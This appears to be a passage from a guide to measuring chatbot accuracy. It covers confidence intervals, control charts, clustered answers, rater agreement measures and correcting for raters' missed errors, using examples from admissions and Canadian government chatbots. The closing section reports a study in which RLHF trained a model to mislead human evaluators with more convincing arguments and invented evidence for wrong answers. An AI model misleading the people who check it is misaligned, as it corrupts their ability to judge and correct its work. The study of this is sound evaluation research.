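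Long told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts, "I'd take the 100,000 sample over 167 any day" (*Evidence*, 2025). The larger sample is the agency's own review of recorded calls, which puts accuracy at 92%. The margin of error for 100,000 calls is about 0.2 points, but it reflects only chance in which calls were drawn. If the agency's reviewers miss mistakes, the accuracy figure will still be wrong however many calls they review.

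### When raters read every answer

The MARAUS raters seem to have read the whole log, so *n* equals *N* and the factor above is zero. The 92% therefore has no sampling error as a description of those 6,079 answers. But the university also wants to know how well the chatbot works for applicants who haven't asked anything yet, and for that purpose the log is a sample. If other applicants had written in that fortnight, or the LLM had worded its answers differently, the number of errors would have been different.

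*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes the same argument about benchmarks. It treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen set, and recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error with every score. For MARAUS, the standard error is 0.35 points, which gives an interval of 91.3% to 92.7%.

The interval describes only how much accuracy could vary by luck with the same chatbot and the same kind of applicant. The people who wrote in during two summer weeks aren't a random draw from all future applicants, so accuracy in October could easily fall outside the interval.

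Luck affects a single day's accuracy figure much more, and the university would want to know whether MARAUS's worst day, at 87%, meant something had broken.

### Building a control chart

A control chart plots daily values against limits that luck alone would rarely cross. A university could build one for its chatbot as follows.

1. Choose a baseline period in which nobody changed the chatbot, its documents or the raters.
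2. Divide all the correct answers in that period by all the answers counted. This is the centre line, which for MARAUS is 92%. Averaging the daily percentages would give quiet days too much weight.
3. Calculate each day's standard error from the centre line and the number of answers checked that day.
4. Draw limits three standard errors above and below the centre line. They will be wide on quiet days and narrow on busy ones.
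5. Plot each day's accuracy. If it falls outside the limits, read that day's wrong answers and look for a cause.
6. Watch for long runs too. A small, lasting drop may never cross a limit, but luck would put eight given days in a row below the centre line only about once in 256 times.
7. After a permanent change to the chatbot, calculate a new centre line.

If the true accuracy of MARAUS was 92% every day, the limits would be:

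| Answers checked that day | Standard error | Limits | Where 87% falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 (quietest day) | 2.0 points | 86% to 98% | Inside |
| 434 (average day) | 1.3 points | 88% to 96% | Below |
| 797 (busiest day) | 1.0 points | 89% to 95% | Below |

An accuracy of 87% on the quietest day would mean about 23 wrong answers where one would expect 14. Chance alone would produce a day at least that bad about once in 50 such days, so the university would not need to look for a fault. On the busiest day, 87% would mean about 104 wrong answers where one would expect 64. That is more than five standard errors below the centre line, and the university should treat it as a warning. An accuracy of 87% falls below the limits on any day with more than about 265 questions. The best day's accuracy, 94%, would be within the limits even on the busiest day.

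The chart's limits are set at three standard errors, rather than the 1.96 used for confidence intervals, because each day adds another chance of a false alarm. With limits at 1.96 standard errors, a chatbot whose accuracy never changed would have about a 51% chance of at least one false alarm in two weeks, compared with about 4% with limits at three.

However, the chart is slow to show small changes. If accuracy fell from 92% to 89%, the accuracy measured on an average MARAUS day would have only about a 27% chance of being below the lower limit.

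The control chart's limits are too narrow when the daily sample is very large. With 10,000 checked answers a day, they are less than a percentage point from the centre line, so ordinary differences between a Monday and a Saturday will cross them. A team with this much data should base its limits on how much accuracy has varied between normal days.

### What it costs to detect a small change

To detect a small drop reliably, a team has to compare longer periods. The number of answers it needs depends on the power it wants, which is the chance that the comparison will detect the drop if the drop is real. For 80% power and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of answers to check in each period is:

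*n* = 7.84 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. Telling 92% accuracy from 89% takes about 1,500 checked answers in each period, or 3,000 in all. That is 50 hours of reading at a minute per answer. A team that checked 50 answers a day would need a month before the change and a month after.

The smaller the change, the more answers must be checked to detect it. Detecting a drop from 92% to 87% takes about 590 answers per period, but detecting a drop from 92% to 91% takes about 12,200. Most universities will never be able to detect a one-point change by hand, so they shouldn't announce a one-point rise as an improvement.

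Checking too few answers can also be falsely reassuring. With 400 answers in each period, a team has only about a 30% chance of detecting a fall from 92% to 89%, so finding no significant change is weak evidence that accuracy hasn't fallen.

### Answers that go wrong together

All these formulas assume that answers are independent, meaning one wrong answer doesn't make another more likely. Answers in the same conversation often aren't independent. If MARAUS loses track of an applicant's province, for example, it may get several answers wrong. The university learns less about overall accuracy from five related mistakes than from five unrelated ones.

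The design effect corrects for this:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Here *m* is the number of checked answers per conversation, and *r* measures how strongly answers in the same conversation tend to be right or wrong together. The value of *r* is 0 if the answers are independent and 1 if every conversation is either all right or all wrong. Dividing the total number of checked answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would measure accuracy with the same precision.

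If MARAUS conversations have three answers each and *r* is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6, so the 6,079 answers give as much precision as about 3,800 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √1.6, or 26%. On the busiest day, the lower limit moves from 89.1% to 88.4%, so 87% is still a warning. But 87% now falls below the lower limit only on days with more than about 424 questions, which is close to the daily average. Detecting a fall from 92% to 89% takes 2,400 answers per period instead of 1,500.

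The correction can be much larger. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found that allowing for groups of related questions could make the standard error more than three times as large on popular benchmarks. The Wilson interval doesn't account for these groups, because it also assumes the questions are independent. For grouped questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* favours a Bayesian method that models the groups directly.

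The answers that the auditors got from the Canada Revenue Agency may be clustered too. An accuracy of 17% can't be a share of 50 calls, since 8 correct calls would be 16% and 9 would be 18%. The auditors report asking "a maximum of 5 questions", so they may have counted questions instead of calls. If one poorly trained employee answered all the questions in a call, those answers would tend to be wrong together. The phrase could also mean that the auditors used only five questions in all, and then the results would depend heavily on which five they chose.

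A random sample from a large log avoids most of the problem within conversations, because it will rarely include two answers from the same one. Popular questions are harder to deal with. If 300 applicants ask about tuition in separate conversations and the fee in the chatbot's documents is out of date, that one mistake adds 300 wrong answers to the log. Anyone calculating a standard error for such a day should treat answers to the same question as a cluster.

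### When raters find no errors

By the rule of three, when raters find no errors in *n* independent answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 30 answers, that is 10%. The standard error formula is misleading here because it gives zero, which would mean that the chatbot certainly never makes errors.

If the true error rate is *e*, the chance that *n* answers are all correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *e* is about 3/*n*. Showing with 95% confidence that a chatbot is wrong less than 1% of the time therefore takes about 300 answers without a mistake.

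So it is important to say how many answers a perfect score covers. The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025) ran trials of AI Answers, a chatbot that answers questions from Canadian government websites. The government announced its 2025 budget during one trial, and the office reports that every question the public asked about the budget received a clear and accurate answer. It doesn't say how many questions there were. A perfect score on 20 questions would be consistent with an error rate of up to 15%, and on 300 questions with a rate of up to 1%.

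### Why accuracy really changes

A change in accuracy that is too large to be due to chance may come from different questions or raters rather than from a change in the chatbot.

A new model version tends to affect many subjects at once, starting on a particular date. The university may not have chosen that date, because a supplier can update a model on its own. Recording the model version with every answer makes it much easier to tell when a version change is the cause.

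Editing a document usually affects answers on one subject. If someone uploads a new fee table with a misplaced row, answers about fees will suddenly get worse while answers about dormitories stay the same. The raters should also check whether the facts have changed since the documents were last updated.

A new rater, or an existing one who has become stricter, can change the accuracy figure even if the answers are no better or worse. To test for this, a team can mix 100 answers from the earlier period into the new batch, with the original marks hidden. If raters passed 92 of them in June but only 85 in July, some of the apparent decline comes from the marking.

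The mix of questions is the easiest cause to overlook, because the overall figure can fall while accuracy in every category stays the same. In this invented example, applicants ask 2,000 questions in each month:

| | June: correct ÷ asked | July: correct ÷ asked | Accuracy in both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple look-ups | 1,455 ÷ 1,500 | 1,164 ÷ 1,200 | 97% |
| Score calculations | 385 ÷ 500 | 616 ÷ 800 | 77% |
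| All questions | 1,840 ÷ 2,000 (92%) | 1,780 ÷ 2,000 (89%) | |

The drop from 92% to 89% is more than three standard errors, so it isn't luck. But the chatbot is as accurate as before in both categories, and applicants are asking more questions from the harder one. Even if its accuracy had risen by one percentage point in each category, the July figure would have been only 90%.

To remove the effect of the mix, a team can apply June's proportions to July's accuracy in each category. This gives 0.75 × 97% + 0.25 × 77% = 92%, the same as in June. The team should also publish the unadjusted 89%, because that is the accuracy applicants experienced in July. The difference between the two figures could matter for MARAUS, since Nguyen-Duc and colleagues found that wrong answers were distributed differently across categories such as personalised conversations and ambiguous questions.

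The Canadian audit found such a gap in recorded calls about individual taxes. Staff were accurate 93% of the time on questions about the caller's own account and 50% of the time on general ones. If general questions rose from 20% to 40% of calls, overall accuracy would fall from 84% to 76%, even if accuracy on each type of question stayed the same. But the 50% is very uncertain. The auditors reviewed 51 calls on this subject, and if they counted each call once, only a split of 43 account calls and 8 general ones fits their percentages. Four correct calls out of eight give an interval of 22% to 78%.

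### Several causes at once

Several real changes often happen at once. On 7 November 2025, the Canada Revenue Agency widened the range of topics its generative chatbot covered, according to its *100-day Service Improvement Plan*. The agency's briefing notes had announced an increase from 6,000 web pages to over 18,000. New pages let the chatbot answer new questions, and business owners who find it useful may come back with harder ones. Comparing accuracy in October and December would therefore not show how the new pages affected answers to questions the chatbot already handled.

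The AI Answers trials have the same difficulty. Accuracy was 94% in the first trial, 95% in the second and 96.7% in the third. Evaluators checked 994 answers in the second trial and 1,155 in the third, so the 1.7-point rise between them has a standard error of 0.87 points. The rise is almost exactly 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the 95% is rounded, so the unrounded rise could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 2.5 standard errors.

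The earlier rise, from 94% to 95%, could easily be due to chance. The Canada.ca Experience Office gives two different sizes for the first check, 800 questions in one place and 13% of the total, or about 229, in another. The smaller number fits its statement that experts evaluated 30% of all questions across the three trials. With either size, the rise is less than one standard error.

The share of "golden" answers (fully correct and useful) rose from 66% to 80.5% between the same two trials. That is more than four standard errors even with the smaller sample, so luck alone doesn't explain it. But the invitation to use AI Answers appeared on 2 web pages in the first trial, 12 in the second and 112 in the third, which brought in people with different questions. In the third trial, staff from the partner departments evaluated questions about their own content, and 174 of the evaluations were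 automatic. The chatbot probably did improve, given how much work went into it, but the size of the improvement can't be worked out from these figures.

### Asking the same questions again

Asking the chatbot the same set of questions every week helps to separate these causes, because the mix of questions in that set can't change. If accuracy on the fixed set stays level while accuracy in the log falls, the likely explanations are a new mix of questions in the log or a change in the marking. If both fall, the first things to check are the model and the documents.

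A fixed set of questions can also detect a change with fewer answers, because each question is compared with itself. Suppose a chatbot gets 184 of 200 questions right one week and 178 the next, a fall from 92% to 89%. With two separate random samples of 200, a gap at least that large would arise by luck about 31% of the time. But if both weeks used the same questions, and six answers went from right to wrong while none went from wrong to right, a result that one-sided would arise by luck only about 3% of the time.

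That calculation works only if the raters apply the same standard both times and the six changed answers don't share a cause. If all six are about tuition, the university has probably found one faulty document rather than a general decline in the chatbot's accuracy. Some answers will also change between runs by chance, and asking each question several times every week shows how much variation is normal.

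When a fact such as a deadline changes, the university has to update the expected answer, or the chatbot's correct answers will be marked wrong. If the developers keep adjusting the chatbot until it passes these 200 questions, the score will rise faster than accuracy for real applicants. It is best to hide some of the questions from the developers, and to add new ones from the log each season while continuing to ask the old ones.

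## How far raters agree

A confidence interval accounts for chance in which answers the raters read, but not for the possibility that someone else would have marked the same answers differently. Checking for that requires a second rater to mark some of the same answers without seeing the first rater's verdicts.

If two raters disagree on 10 of 100 answers, and each answer has one right verdict, at least 10 of their 200 verdicts are wrong. Agreement is evidence that a verdict is right, but not proof, because both raters may have made the same mistake. For example, if last year's notice gives the date as 31 July, two raters who rely on it will both mark "31 July" correct, even if the date has since changed.

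### Raw agreement, kappa and AC1

Raw agreement is the share of answers to which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose they mark the same 100 answers from an admissions chatbot:

| | Second rater: correct | Second rater: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: correct | 87 | 5 |
| First rater: wrong | 5 | 3 |

The two raters agree on 90 of the 100 answers, so raw agreement is 90%. Each marks 92 answers correct, which gives an accuracy of 92%. But of the 13 answers that at least one of them marks wrong, they agree on only 3. If a third person settled the 10 answers they disagree on, accuracy could end up anywhere from 87% to 97%.

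High raw agreement is easy to get when nearly every answer is correct. If each rater had picked 8 answers at random and marked those wrong, without reading anything, they would still have agreed on about 85 of the 100. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the raw agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. In the example, *p*ₑ is 0.92 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.853, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.853) ÷ (1 − 0.853) = 0.32. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

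With a worse chatbot, the same raw agreement would give a much higher kappa. If both raters had marked the same 45 answers correct and the same 45 wrong, and each had marked a different five of the other 10 correct, raw agreement would still be 90%. But chance agreement would be only 50%, so kappa would be 0.80.

Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two verdicts, it is

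*p*ₑ = 2 × *q* × (1 − *q*)

where *q* is the average share of answers that the raters mark correct. The idea is that raters guess only on hard answers, and that there can't be many hard answers if nearly all the verdicts are the same. In the example, *p*ₑ is 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.147, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.147) ÷ (1 − 0.147) = 0.88.

The same 100 pairs of verdicts give a raw agreement of 90%, a kappa of 0.32 and an AC1 of 0.88. Deployed chatbots are mostly right, so this gap between kappa and the other two measures will come up often, and a team could make its raters look careless or excellent by choosing which measure to report.

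### Which measure to report

The main complaint about kappa is that it depends on the chatbot's accuracy as well as the raters'. Suppose two raters each misjudge 5% of answers, independently of each other. They will agree on 90.5% of answers whatever the chatbot's accuracy. But kappa will be 0.81 if half the answers are wrong, 0.56 if 8% are wrong and 0.25 if 2% are wrong. A university that improved its chatbot would see kappa fall even if its raters were as careful as before.

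AC1 has the opposite problem, because it can be high even when the raters don't know which answers are wrong. The two raters who each picked 8 answers at random would get a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.83, not far below the 0.88 of the raters who read the answers.

Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) report both measures in *ragR* and treat them as complementary. Two people annotated the output of a question-answering system that drew on an anatomy textbook, a policy brief about social media and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Among other tasks, they judged whether the retrieved passages supported each statement in a reference answer. They disagreed about exactly one statement per document. The number of statements that both called unsupported is calculated from the published figures.

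| Document | Statements | Both said unsupported | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy textbook | 62 | 4 | 98% | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Policy brief | 38 | 1 | 97% | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| *Alice* | 30 | 0 | 97% | 0 | 0.97 |

For *Alice*, one annotator marked all 30 statements supported and the other marked 29. The resulting kappa of 0 doesn't mean that they were careless. They marked almost no faults, so neither kappa nor the AC1 of 0.97 shows much about whether they would recognise the same ones.

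When Rehman and colleagues compared an automated judge with the annotators, kappa was the more useful measure. The judge decided whether the passages supported each statement in the system's own answers. For the policy brief, it agreed with the annotators on 93% of statements on average, and AC1 was also 0.93. Rehman and colleagues call this agreement very strong. But kappa was −0.01, because the judge and the annotators seldom picked the same statements as unsupported. A team that relied on the 93% would badly overestimate the judge's ability to find made-up statements.

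Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FDE-Bench*, found that raw agreement can even rank two tasks in the wrong order. Two experts checked 1,303 answers from an LLM playing a business customer. They agreed on 99.0% of verdicts about whether an answer was consistent with earlier ones, with a kappa of 0.97. They also judged whether the case documents supported or contradicted each answer. On the 1,170 answers where both experts were sure, they agreed on all but about five, or 99.6%, but kappa was only 0.29. The published figures imply that they agreed on only one of the six answers that either of them called contradicted.

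It is best to publish the four counts, as in the first table above, so that anyone can calculate all three measures. If there is room for only one figure besides raw agreement, it should be the share of suspected errors that both raters identified, because an admissions office will understand "3 of 13" far more easily than a kappa of 0.32.

### Near-perfect scores with almost no agreement

Rating scales have the same difficulty when nearly every score is at the top. In *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026), three annotators scored 100 answers from a system that uses the Danish national encyclopedia to answer questions. They rated faithfulness, meaning whether the retrieved sources supported the claims, from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.78. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa that works with scales and more than two raters, was 0.01 for faithfulness. It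 was 0.50 for relevance and 0.60 for the quality of the retrieved sources, where the scores were more spread out.

An alpha of 0.01 means that when annotators took off a point, they mostly didn't take it off the same answers. The paper mistakenly attributes the low alpha to the bunching of scores near 5, saying that even perfectly consistent annotators would get about zero if nearly every answer received the same score. If all three annotators had given a 4 to the same five answers and a 5 to the rest, alpha would have been 1. (If every score had been identical, alpha would have been undefined.)

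Still, the scores weren't pure noise, since their average over the three annotators had a correlation of 0.59 with an automated judge's scores. Alpha may be low because some annotators were generally stricter than others, which lowers it even if they rank the answers in a similar order. The high average is good evidence that the annotators saw few serious problems, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which answers to repair.

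### Rating a whole answer or one sentence at a time

In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether raters agree more when they judge a long answer one sentence at a time. They took 100 questions that patients had sent to K Health, an online health service. Each question had three answers, one from physicians and one each from the LLMs GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Six physicians hired through a freelance website rated the 300 answers, with three rating each answer. They judged whether an answer was medically correct, was relevant to the question, and explained the risks.

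The physicians used two methods in alternating batches. In one, they read an answer and rated it as a whole. In the other, they rated six randomly chosen sentences one at a time, each highlighted within the full answer. Both methods came with a written guide with definitions and examples.

Bologna and colleagues report Randolph's kappa, which is calculated as if raters choosing at random would pick each verdict equally often. It doesn't correct for one verdict being much more common than the others. For the admissions example, it would be 0.80, while Cohen's kappa is 0.32, so the results below aren't comparable with Cohen's kappa. The ranges reflect two ways of handling the sentence ratings.

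| | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Explaining risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

Bologna and colleagues recommend rating correctness sentence by sentence and relevance for the whole answer. A rater can compare one factual sentence with a reference, but relevance depends on the sentences taken together. Neither method worked well for risks, because the rater has to think of what the answer should have mentioned but didn't.

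Rating sentence by sentence may improve agreement on correctness less than it appears to. Averaged over the three sources of answers, the correctness score was 0.88 for whole answers and 0.97 for single sentences. Two raters who each passed 97% of items at random would agree about 94% of the time, roughly as often as the physicians did. Some or even most of the improvement could therefore come from faults being rarer in single sentences than in whole answers.

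The answers written by physicians had the largest change in correctness, from 0.78 when rated as whole answers to 0.99 when rated sentence by sentence. They were shorter than the LLMs' answers, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook length for quality. That is plausible, but the raters may also have noticed omissions. An answer that gives the closing date but leaves out the certificate has no false sentence, so rating single sentences would not reveal the omission. A university that counts incomplete answers as wrong needs someone to judge the whole answer.

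### What a small budget buys

On average, the physicians took 239 seconds to rate a whole answer and 460 seconds to rate six sentences. At their pay of $25 an hour, that is $1.66 and $3.19 per answer. They found rating sentences harder but less frustrating, and they were no less confident in those ratings.

Bologna and colleagues also tried a shorter version that kept only three of the six sentence ratings. Its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the full ones. Rating three sentences should take about as long as rating a whole answer, so the shorter version is attractive for comparing the average quality of several systems.

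Checking a random sample of sentences is much less suitable for deciding whether a particular answer is right. If one sentence in an eight-sentence answer is false, a rater who checks three at random will miss it five times out of eight, and a rater who checks six will still miss it a quarter of the time.

At the physicians' speed and pay, $500 buys 20 hours, or about 300 ratings of whole answers. That could cover 300 answers rated once or 100 answers rated by three people each. To estimate accuracy, a better plan is to have one person rate 250 answers and a second person rate 50 of the same answers. This is nearly as precise as rating 300 answers once, and it shows whether the ratings depend heavily on the rater.

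### Slips, unclear guides and differences of opinion

Raters disagree for three main reasons, and a single agreement figure combines them all.

A slip is a mistake that the rater would correct on a second look, such as reading "30 July" as "20 July". Having raters re-mark old answers can show whether they have become stricter, and it also catches slips. Bologna and colleagues had each physician rate six answers again. When rating whole answers, the physicians repeated their verdict on correctness 97% of the time, on relevance 86% of the time and on risks 47% of the time. These percentages are rough, since they correspond to 35, 31 and 17 out of 36. Still, the physicians often didn't reproduce their own ratings on risks, so it isn't surprising that they disagree with one another.

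A guide is unclear if careful people can read it in different ways. Bologna and colleagues' definition of explaining risks included giving details of "all potential consequences". Almost no answer could meet that standard if a rater took it literally, but a more relaxed rater might accept an answer that mentioned the main danger. Disagreements of this kind tend to involve one type of answer. If seven of ten split verdicts involve clarifying questions, for example, the guide needs a rule about them.

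Raters have a real difference of opinion if they understand the guide the same way, have checked the same facts and still reach different verdicts. One admissions officer may consider an exception too rare to mention to an applicant, while another thinks leaving it out is reckless. More training may not settle this, and it shouldn't if both positions are reasonable.

With a more specific reference, raters can settle some of these differences through simple checks. Bologna and colleagues suggest trying risk checklists. An admissions office could list the conditions that an answer about each deadline has to include, such as the certificate for priority points. Its officers would then argue once about what belongs on the list, instead of every time they mark an answer. Where raters still disagree, the university can let a named person decide, or publish the range from the share of answers both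 raters passed to the share at least one passed.

### A steady ranking is not an accurate score

At the first TREC question-answering track in 1999, Voorhees and Tice found that assessors legitimately disagreed about whether a response answered a question. The comparison between systems remained stable despite these disagreements. People who test search engines had long seen the same pattern when assessors judged which documents were relevant.

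This can happen because a strict assessor is usually strict with every system. Suppose a lenient assessor scores three chatbots at 90%, 85% and 80%, and a strict one scores them at 84%, 79% and 74%. Both rank the chatbots in the same order, so a buyer choosing among them could use either set of scores.

A stable ranking doesn't tell a university how often its own chatbot is right, or which of two assessors is closer to the truth when they disagree by 6 points. In the study by Li and colleagues, one expert considered 96% of the simulated customer's answers supported by the case documents, and the other 90%. Most of the gap arose because the second expert marked "uncertain" 117 times, compared with 51 for the first. If those had been an admissions chatbot's answers, the second expert would have reported more than twice as many unsupported or doubtful answers as the first.

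The TREC result is more useful for comparing two versions of one chatbot, if the same people mark both. But even a ranking can depend on how raters mark. In Bologna and colleagues' study, physicians' answers scored much lower on correctness than those of GPT-4 and Llama when raters judged whole answers, but the same as GPT-4's and higher than Llama's when raters judged sentences. If a new version writes shorter answers, two raters who feel differently about brevity may disagree about whether it is better.

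### Pilot rounds and overlapping assignments

Raters should look for unclear rules in the guide before the real marking starts, when fixing them takes the least work. In a pilot round, all the raters mark the same 30 or so answers alone, compare their verdicts and rewrite the rules that caused trouble. They should then test the new guide on different answers, because they will remember their decisions about the first set. Bologna and colleagues ran two pilots and asked physicians to explain ratings that were far from everyone else's.

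During the real marking, some answers should go to two raters, who shouldn't know which answers are shared or discuss them until both have finished. A team marking 400 random answers could choose 80 of them at random for a second reading, which would take an extra 80 minutes at a minute per answer. Spending that time on 80 new answers would only narrow the margin of error from 2.7 to 2.4 points, assuming 92% accuracy. In the example of 100 answers, settling the split verdicts could move accuracy by up to 5 points, so the second reading is the better use of the time.

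An overlap of this size can reveal a serious problem but is too small to measure agreement precisely. With the 100 answers in the example, the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from about 0 to above 0.6, which is another reason to publish the counts.

Having the second rater check only the answers that the first one marked wrong saves time, but it pushes the measured accuracy up. Suppose the first rater marks 80 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the two raters differ as often as in the example. The second rater would overturn 50 of those 80 verdicts, raising accuracy from 92% to 97%. If the second rater also checked the other 920 answers, they would mark about 50 of them wrong, which would bring accuracy back down to 92%.

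### Adjudication

In adjudication, a third person settles split verdicts. For an admissions chatbot, this should be someone who knows the rules well and sees both raters' reasons but not their names. The adjudicator should go by the evidence instead of counting votes. If two raters pass an answer but a third has found the rule it breaks, the third is right.

The team should calculate agreement before adjudication, because afterwards there are no disagreements left to count. The adjudicator's decisions also help the team check the ratings of answers that only one person read. If the adjudicator sides with the stricter rater in nine of ten disagreements, the measured accuracy for those answers is probably too high.

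### Marking without overlap

The engineers who checked Wandbot divided its 132 replies among themselves so that each reply went to only one person, which kept the reading to a minimum. Discussing the doubtful cases probably made their verdicts more consistent. But Weights & Biases acknowledges that adjusting the criteria along the way worked only because the annotators were experts, and it advises teams that hire annotators to work closely with them.

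Because no two engineers marked the same reply independently, nobody can tell a strict engineer from one who happened to get difficult questions. If one engineer had passed 10 of 20 replies and another 16, the difference could have come from the questions, luck or the engineers' standards. It is also impossible to check how much the 66.7% accuracy depended on who read which reply. Having a second engineer read 30 of the replies would have added 23% to the work. The second readers would have had to mark those replies before discussing them, since people who settle a case together will agree about it.

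Some practitioners avoid disagreement between raters by having only one judge. AI Evals FAQ's *What’s a minimum viable evaluation setup?* (2025) advises teams to spend 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change, with a single domain expert as a "benevolent dictator" who decides what counts as good. This is sensible for a small team that wants to improve its chatbot quickly, because one person can immediately decide what a vague rule means and the team doesn't need a precise accuracy figure.

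One expert isn't enough for a published accuracy figure, because the figure will reflect that expert's slips and any unusual opinions about what an applicant needs to know. If the university can't find a second person, the expert should at least re-mark 50 old answers after a few weeks, although this wouldn't show whether another admission officer would have given the same verdicts.

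## What raters miss, and how to correct for it

Raters can agree on a verdict and all be wrong. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best one caught 71 errors, and together they caught 93. Every reviewer missed the other seven, so any measure of agreement would have treated those as unanimous. All seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

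Human raters can all make the same mistake too, for example when they rely on the same outdated notice. To find out how often raters are wrong, somebody has to give them answers already known to be right or wrong, or check their verdicts afterwards.

### Two kinds of mistake

A rater can pass a wrong answer or reject a correct one, so there are two error rates:

false acceptance rate *f* = wrong answers marked correct ÷ all wrong answers

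false rejection rate *r* = correct answers marked wrong ÷ all correct answers

Suppose a chatbot gives 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and its raters have an *f* of 40% and an *r* of 2%. They pass 40 of the wrong answers and reject 18 of the correct ones, so they report an accuracy of 92.2% instead of 90%. About 94% of their verdicts are right, even though they miss 40% of the errors.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. If *p* is the true accuracy, raters pass a share 1 − *r* of the correct answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones. The accuracy they observe, *a*, is therefore:

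*a* = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives *a* = *f* + *p*(1 − *r* − *f*), and solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (*a* − *f*) ÷ (1 − *r* − *f*)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way and credits it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. It is also the correction given above for automatic judges, with different letters. (There, *r* was the share of wrong answers that the judge rejected, which is 1 − *f* here.)

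The next table applies the correction to MARAUS's 92%, assuming that its raters wrongly rejected 2% of correct answers.

| False acceptance rate | True accuracy | Wrong answers among the 6,079 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | about 410 |
| 40% | 90% | about 630 |
| 65% | 82% | about 1,100 |

Nguyen-Duc and colleagues report neither error rate, so we can't tell which row is closest to the true accuracy. In the first row, the true accuracy is higher than reported because the raters wrongly reject more answers than they wrongly accept. With *r* at 2%, the two kinds of mistake cancel out if the raters miss 23% of the errors. If they miss more than that, the reported 92% is too high.

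### When the correction breaks down

If *f* and *r* add up to 100%, raters pass wrong answers at the same rate as correct ones. Their verdicts then contain no information about accuracy, and the formula divides by zero. When the sum is close to 100%, the result is unreliable.

The formula can also give impossible results. If raters pass 99% of answers, *f* is 40% and *r* is 2%, the corrected accuracy is 102%. Raters who wrongly reject 2% of correct answers should pass at most 98% of the answers in a large log, so either the estimate of *r* is too high for this log or one of the figures is off by chance.

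The error rates may also not apply to the answers being corrected, and this problem is harder to spot. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the formula to 65,704 pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers, which an AI judge had classed as similar or not. The researchers had measured the judge's error rates without any pairs in which both items came from human reviewers, and they say it is plausible but untested that the rates hold for those pairs. With human raters, as with an automatic judge, it is safer to measure *f* and *r* separately for each type of question.

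Even when the rates do apply, they are only estimates. Suppose raters pass 92% of 400 random answers from the log. The university also gives them 60 answers that it knows to be wrong, of which they pass 24 (40%), and 200 that it knows to be correct, of which they reject 4 (2%). The corrected accuracy is 90%. Its standard error, from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, is:

√(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *p*²*r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁) ÷ (1 − *r* − *f*)

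Here *n* is the number of logged answers, *m*₀ the number of known wrong answers and *m*₁ the number of known correct ones. The result is 3.0 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 84% to 96%. The uncorrected interval, 89% to 95%, is narrower, but it leaves out the raters' mistakes.

In this example, the uncertainty in *r* affects the accuracy estimate more than the uncertainty in *f*, because *r* applies to the 90% of answers that are correct and *f* only to the other 10%. With 24 out of 60, *f* could be anywhere from 29% to 53%, which would put the true accuracy between 91% and 87%. With 4 out of 200, *r* could be anywhere from 0.8% to 5%, which would put the true accuracy between 88% and 95%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* therefore recommends testing the judge mostly on correct answers when the system is good. Its rule gives about two wrong answers for every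 five correct ones here.

Resampling is an alternative to the formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* randomly redrew both the papers and the judge's error rates 10,000 times and recalculated the corrected figure each time. The spread of the results gave an interval that accounted for the uncertainty from both.

### How many errors raters miss

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured *f* in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a study of whether RLHF makes a model more often right or only more convincing. RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people are likely to approve of.

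Researchers gave an LLM a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, and asked it to choose one answer and argue for it. Thirty-five freelancers then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage and earned twice as much for a correct decision. The researchers knew the right answers because three to five other people had worked on each question without a time limit.

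The freelancers accepted 41.0% of the model's wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% afterwards, although the model's accuracy barely improved. With a different source of human approval for the training, the rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Among students who had ten minutes to check computer programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The freelancers used the full three minutes both before and after, so lack of effort doesn't explain the change. After training, the model's arguments for its wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable.

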